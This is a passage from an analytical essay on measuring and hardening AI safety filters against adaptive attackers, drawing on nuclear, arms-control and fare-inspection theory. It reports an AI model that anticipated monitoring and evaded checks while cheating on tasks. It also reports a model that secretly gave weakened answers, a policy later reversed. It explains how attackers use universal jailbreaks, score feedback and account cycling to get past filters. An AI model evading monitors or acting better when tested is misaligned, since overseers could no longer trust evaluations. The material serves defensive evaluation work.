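| New base rate | Confirm it from a sample of flags, then recalculate the threshold |
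| New harmless traffic | Measure false alarms in a shadow deployment |
| New language or longer inputs | Test recall and false alarms in the new range |
| New harm policy | Relabel the affected examples, retrain if necessary, and test again |
| New classifier, or a new guarded model with a probe | Test every range on the list |

The last row limits how much time this saves. If the classifier stays the same, adding Burmese can't change its results in English, so the company only has to test Burmese. A new classifier can change the results anywhere, as the losses with Flash Lite and Llama Guard 4 show. Replacing the guarded model is one of the most common changes, and if the filter uses a probe, the company has to retrain the probe too.

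Small tests can still reveal large failures. American nuclear inspection tests the procedure on at least 30 flaws, with no misses allowed, and gives each inspector a smaller test. The NRC calculates that an inspector who finds only half of all flaws has a 3% chance of finding five out of five, while one who finds 95% has a 77% chance. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of catching five out of five, so a test of that size would almost certainly have exposed it. But a filter whose recall had slipped from 90% to 80% would still pass a five-example test a third of the time. A company could use small tests to check many combinations of language and length for large drops in recall, and save large tests for the most dangerous kinds of misuse.

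The company could also run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful examples, provided that neither was trained on them. If the new classifier catches all of 299 independent examples that the old one caught, the company can be 95% confident that the new one would miss no more than about 1% of similar examples.

Outside approval can also slow updates down. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers of devices that use AI get planned changes approved in advance. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes it intends to make, the data and tests it will use to check them, and the risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still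 need a new application.

A plan for a safety filter might allow monthly retraining if the new version keeps false alarms below 0.1% in a shadow deployment and has at least 90% recall for every listed language and input length. An outside evaluator would approve the plan once, and the company could release each update as soon as it passed. If an update failed, the company could keep the old classifier. It may not have that option when the guarded model is replaced, because the old probe can't read the new model. The plan should state whether the new model has to wait for a working probe or can launch with a slower filter that reads its text.

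## When the source of defects adapts to the inspector

An approved update plan covers the changes that a company makes itself, but attackers also change what the filter receives. Unlike cracks in a manufactured part, their requests change in response to inspection. Someone who wants help with a weapon can find out which requests the filter blocks and send different ones.

When attackers adapt to a filter, its recall on a fixed test set stops predicting its recall in use. Suppose a test set covers 20 ways of asking for harmful help, in equal numbers. A filter catches 99% of the requests in 19 of them and 20% in the last, so its average recall is 95%. If attackers discover the weak spot, they will all use it, and recall will fall to 20% even though the filter hasn't changed. The relevant figure is therefore recall against the attacker's best choice.

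Arms-control researchers noticed this problem early. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line under a treaty that limits military production. He warns that someone may tamper with the items beforehand to make a violation harder to detect. Random sampling protects a buyer against chance, but it doesn't help if the supplier has moved the defective items elsewhere before the inspection.

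### Repeated attempts and bans

Attackers can also try again. If a filter has 99% recall and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If the company bans an account at its third flag, an attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts has only a 3% chance (1 − 0.99³) of succeeding before the ban.

Bans help even more when the attacker needs many answers. Suppose a project takes 20 harmful answers, and the filter is the one in the worked example, which has a recall of 76%. If an account is banned at its third flag, the attacker has to get at least 20 of her first 22 requests past the filter, which has a probability of about 1 in 18 billion. The table gives the chance of success on one account under this rule.

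| Recall | One answer needed | Five answers needed | Twenty answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | 1 in 480 million | practically zero |
| 76% | 56% | 1.1% | 1 in 18 billion |
| 50% | 88% | 23% | 1 in 16,500 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 97% | 62% |
| 1% | almost certain | almost certain | 99.9% |

So a mediocre filter could give excellent protection against long projects, as long as its mistakes are independent and banned users stay banned.

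But the rule would also ban harmless users. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a programmer who sends 10,000 harmless exchanges a year gets five flags on average and has an 88% chance of getting at least three. If the company reset the count every month, her chance of a ban during the year would fall to about 10%, which is still far too high. A biologist's risk would be higher because her false alarms would come in clusters. A company therefore needs to check the flags before it bans anyone. Any reset would also help a patient attacker, who could spread out her attempts to stay under the limit.

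### Why attempts are not independent

OpenAI relies partly on this kind of arithmetic when it expects frequent refusals or bans to hinder long biology projects. For cyberattacks, it expects useful help to take dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if each turn needed a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially.

The difficulty of the attack depends on what the attacker loses when a turn fails. If a single flag forced her to start again from nothing, getting 20 answers in a row past a filter with 76% recall would take more than 3 trillion attempts on average. But she can usually save the answers she already has, so she needs only about 83 attempts on average, which produce about 63 flags. At three flags per account, she needs about 21 accounts. The figure of 1 in 18 billion applies to a single account, so it greatly understates the chance of success for a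 person who can open more.

A reusable jailbreak is an even bigger problem, because once an attacker has a method that works, her next attempt will probably work too. If the method cuts recall from 76% to 1%, her chance of getting all 20 answers on one account rises from 1 in 18 billion to 99.9%. If only 1 attacker in 1,000 has such a method, average recall is still 75.9%, so the company would hardly notice the difference in its tests. But a randomly chosen attacker is about 18 million times as likely to get all 20 answers as she would be if no one had the method.

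OpenAI's own testing shows that the attempts can be far from independent. Until OpenAI blocked it, the attack found by its automated search let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test despite the safeguards. Each task could involve hundreds of interactions. If the safeguards had had even a 5% chance of catching each interaction, independently of the others, fewer than 1 task in 25,000 would have survived 200 interactions. The attack also barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the attack and 83.6% without it.

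For this reason, OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about ones that work on a single task. That seems the right priority, but it means the protection from long projects depends on how hard a universal jailbreak is to find. Recall on ordinary harmful prompts is a poor measure of that difficulty.

### Why inspectors randomise

Mathematicians have studied inspection against an opponent since the 1960s. In an inspection game, the inspector and the person she inspects each choose their best strategy, knowing that the other is doing the same. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents these games as an extension of ordinary statistical testing.

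The smallest version of a game that Dresher devised has two nights and one inspection. It appears in von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The operator of a site wants to break a rule on one of the nights. He doesn't know in advance whether the inspector will come, but he sees her if she does. The inspector gains 1 if she catches a violation, loses 1 if she misses one, and gets 0 if the operator obeys on both nights. Her results for the choices on the first night are:

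| | Operator obeys | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The top row contains a −1 because the operator sees that the inspector has used her only visit, so he breaks the rule on the second night without being caught. If she waits and he obeys, he knows she will come on the second night, so he obeys again and the result is 0.

If the inspector always visits on the same night, whether the first or the second, her opponent acts on the other night and she loses 1.

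Suppose instead that she visits on the first night with probability *p*. If the operator obeys that night, her average result is −p. If he violates, it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. He will pick whichever is worse for her, so she does best by making the two equal:

−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3

Her average loss is then 1/3, compared with 1 for a predictable inspector. By the same calculation, the operator should violate on the first night with probability 1/3.

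She would do even better if he couldn't see her visits. She could then choose either night with equal probability and catch him half the time, and her average loss would be zero. AI companies have this advantage when they review stored conversations, because users can't see that a review has happened.

A company needs to randomise scarce checks, such as human review and detailed account audits, but not the filter, which scores every exchange. If reviewers read only the highest-scoring traffic, they will never see traffic from an attacker whose jailbreak produces low scores. If they also audited a random 1% of accounts each month, the attacker would have about an 11% chance of being audited over a year.

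A company could also choose at random between two classifiers for each exchange. Suppose a jailbreak always gets past one of them and never the other. An attacker using it would have about a 1 in 16,500 chance of getting 20 answers before her third flag. Running both classifiers on every exchange would stop her sooner, but it would cost more and raise more false alarms. Over time, she would presumably look for a jailbreak that gets past both.

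### The recall that deters

Inspection can also deter people from cheating. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who never buys a ticket saves the fare on every trip but pays a fine whenever an inspector checks her. Dodging the fare stops being worthwhile when the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. With invented figures of €3 for the fare and €60 for the fine, inspectors would need to check 5% of passengers.

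For the inspectors, a check that costs €1.50 pays for itself only when at least 2.5% of passengers are dodging. In the game's solution, 2.5% dodge and the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, Munich's treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, so the checks weren't random for the people they were supposed to catch.

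Avenhaus then turns to a state that has signed an arms-control treaty, where the inspection itself can miss a violation. If false alarms are impossible, the state obeys when

recall > gain from an undetected violation / (that gain + penalty for a detected one)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a recall of just over 50% is enough. If the gain is nine times the penalty, recall has to exceed 90%. False alarms slightly raise the required recall because honest actors are sometimes penalized too, which makes honesty less attractive.

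In another version, the inspector always inspects and announces her false alarm rate beforehand, and the state believes her. Her best choice is the lowest rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating. This is also a way to set a threshold. The cost rule takes the base rate of the traffic as given, but here the base rate depends on the threshold, because people decide whether to cheat after they learn how good the inspection is.

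For the filter in the worked example, ignoring the small effect of false alarms on deterrence, the results would be:

| Attacker's gain, in penalties | Recall needed | Threshold | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.00 | 317 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.72 | 33,000 |
| 99 | 99% | 1.67 | 470,000 |

Small penalties weaken deterrence. A state caught breaking a treaty may face sanctions, but a user caught by a filter usually gets a refusal or loses an account. If a new account costs $20 and a harmful answer is worth $2,000 to the user, the filter needs a recall above 99% to deter them, even before allowing for repeated attempts. Some attackers would give up far more than $20. Deterrence may work on a curious student or a small-time fraudster, but a company can't rely on it to stop a committed terrorist.

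### Nuclear safeguards and cars that recognised the test

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) argue that ordinary statistics and decision theory are "not sufficient" for this job, because inspectors have to assume that a state may plan a violation strategically. At an IAEA conference, Krieger proposed calling safeguards effective if a state's best strategy is to obey, and efficient if they achieve this at the lowest cost. By that definition, a detection rate alone isn't enough to judge whether safeguards are effective.

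The agency's stated aim is the "timely detection" of diversion, along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Avenhaus and Krieger therefore calculate how long a violation would go undetected on average, given the number of inspections a year and the chance that each one misses it. A few careful inspections can give the same average detection time as many less careful ones. A company that searches its stored conversations for misuse faces a similar choice. If a weekly search finds half of the remaining attackers, it would take two searches on average to find each one, provided that the search doesn't miss the same people every week.

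The answers are sensitive to the details of the assumptions. Avenhaus and Krieger count 36 combinations, each of which needs its own model, and solve four. One of the assumptions is whether the site's operator plans everything at the start of the year or reacts to inspections as they happen. The agency has also been replacing some scheduled visits with unannounced ones.

Nuclear inspectors use material accountancy to compare the amount of uranium or plutonium that should be at a site with the amount they measure. A shortfall can reveal a theft that nobody saw. AI companies can't check for harmful answers this way, because nothing is missing from a model after it gives one.

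The inspected product can also adapt. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with a defeat device, software that recognised an official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University found by measuring exhaust on the road.

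A monitor that watches an AI model's own behaviour could run into the same problem if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that, in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop isn't clearly good news, because the model could be less aware of tests or could just mention them less. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that it could complete only by cheating, the model sometimes anticipated how it might be monitored and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected.

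Although nobody built these models to cheat on a test, as Volkswagen's engineers built their cars to do, the remedy is similar. Evaluators should make some tests indistinguishable from ordinary use and compare the results with the model's behavior in deployment.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If some jailbreak always exists, recall against the attacker's best choice is always low, so we can't use it to tell a good filter from a bad one. The amount of work it takes to find the jailbreak is a more useful measure. Makers of safes have long used a similar one, rating a safe by how many minutes it withstands an expert with tools.

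Cunningham and colleagues report how many serious vulnerabilities red-teamers found per thousand queries and how many hours some of those vulnerabilities took to find.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Queries per vulnerability | Hours to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.019 | 53,000 | 27 on average, for the four universal ones |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 0.009 | 113,000 | 100, for the only universal one |
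| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.009 | 114,000 | 33 on average, for all five |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.005 | 198,000 | 30, for the only one |

Here a vulnerability is universal if it worked on all eight test questions, not just six or seven.

The rate for the second and third systems is about half that of the first, which suggests progress, though the counts are small. If all three systems were equally easy to break, the later two together would look at least this much better by chance about 8% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions, instructions and rewards before testing the last two systems.

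The person who broke the last system took 30 hours, but all the red-teamers together spent about 1,736 hours on it. An attacker who doesn't know whether she will succeed that quickly should expect to need something closer to the second figure. At $50 an hour, 30 hours would cost $1,500 and 1,736 hours about $87,000. Because the red-teamers found only one serious vulnerability, the true average time to find one could plausibly be anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

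Calculating a probability of detection (POD) requires knowing how many defects there were to find. A POD trial counts how many known cracks the inspector finds, but a red-team trial counts the weaknesses attackers find without knowing the total, so none of these figures is a POD. One vulnerability in 113,000 queries is also not a miss rate, which would imply that the filter has a recall of 99.999%, because most of those queries were failed steps towards a jailbreak, each informed by the ones before it, and the final jailbreak could be used repeatedly.

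The rate also depends on who is attacking. Ten thousand queries from an expert aren't equivalent to ten thousand from a beginner, whereas a 2 mm crack is the same size whoever inspects it. The rate can still help compare two filters if the same people attack both for the same rewards.

Effort figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. As models get better at such searches, attackers can replace skilled work with cheaper computation. The first attacker may also publish her method, and the second then needs only a few minutes. A claim that a filter takes 1,736 hours to break should therefore come with a date, a description of the attackers' tools, and a plan for finding out when someone has shared a jailbreak.

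### Making probing expensive

Even without a better classifier, a company can make attacks harder by banning accounts, which forces the attacker to keep getting new ones. The 21 accounts in the earlier example are a minor expense at $1 each, but they may be a serious obstacle if each needs a verified identity. Verification also burdens honest users and reduces their privacy.

Bans are harder to apply when another company's product sits between the user and the model. OpenAI lets its business customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everybody who uses the product. If a customer leaves the identifier out, an attacker can hide among the product's other users.

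Charging for blocked requests works differently, because every failed attempt costs money. Anthropic says it bills for some of them "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Suppose a blocked request costs one cent. An attacker who needs 113,000 queries would pay at most $1,130, which is small compared with the value of a skilled person's time. An automated search that sends 10 million blocked requests would cost $100,000. The programmer with five false alarms a year would pay five cents. The charge therefore falls mainly on automated searches, which bans and human effort slow down least.

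These measures make it many times harder to find a jailbreak but barely harder to use one that already works, because a successful request produces no flag. To make a working jailbreak harder to use, a company has to find it in its stored traffic.

### Secrecy and public certification

Attackers learn from the filter's responses, so a company has reasons to keep some details secret. The threshold may be one of the least useful to hide, because knowing that it is 3.29 doesn't help an attacker who can't see her own request's score. If she could see the score, she could find out which changes in wording lower it and improve her request step by step. If she could see only whether the request was flagged, she would learn less, but she would still know whether each attempt worked.

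OpenAI's outside testers could see the classifiers' labels in real time, which actual attackers can't. OpenAI says this let the testers probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. The labels probably helped the AI Security Institute find its universal jailbreaks faster, but we can't tell by how much without comparing it with a similar team that didn't have them.

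Anthropic tried hiding the flag itself. Claude Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell her that it won't. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that within two days of the launch, Anthropic announced it would make the safeguard visible and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

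In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic explained that the reversal would force it to accept more false positives while it improved the classifiers, because visible safeguards are easier to work around.

Anthropic was still probably right to reverse the policy. A harmless user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Secret weakening therefore makes each false alarm more damaging, so the cost rule calls for a higher threshold, which lowers recall. The company also loses the complaints from which it would have learned about its false alarms.

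An inspector can even do worse by keeping her odds of visiting secret. In another version of the two-night game, von Stengel supposes that the inspector also loses something when she catches a violation, because deterrence has failed. If she loses half as much as she would from an uncaught violation, his formulas give her an average loss of 2/3. Her average loss falls to 1/3 if she announces that she will visit on the first night with probability 1/3, chooses with a random device that the operator can verify, and keeps only the result secret. The operator then gains nothing by breaking the rule while she still has a visit left, so he waits.

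An AI company could do the same with audits. It could announce that it examines 1% of accounts in detail each month, let an outside auditor confirm that the selection is random, and never reveal which accounts it chose.

Publicly certifying a filter's recall is harder than certifying a weld inspection, because attackers can adapt to what the certificate discloses. A weld certificate can list every weakness of the inspection without affecting which cracks form. If a company published recall for each way of phrasing a biology request, attackers would learn which phrasing to use. Publishing one figure for biology and another for cybersecurity is much less risky, because a weaker cybersecurity filter doesn't help someone who wants to make a pathogen.

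A company can fairly withhold details that might help attackers, as OpenAI does, but a company with a poor result could give the same reason. An outside evaluator with access to the full results could resolve this by publishing the filter's lowest recall across all kinds of request without naming the kind. The public would learn how the filter performs against a well-informed attacker, at least among the attacks the evaluator knew about, and attackers would still have to find the weak spot themselves.
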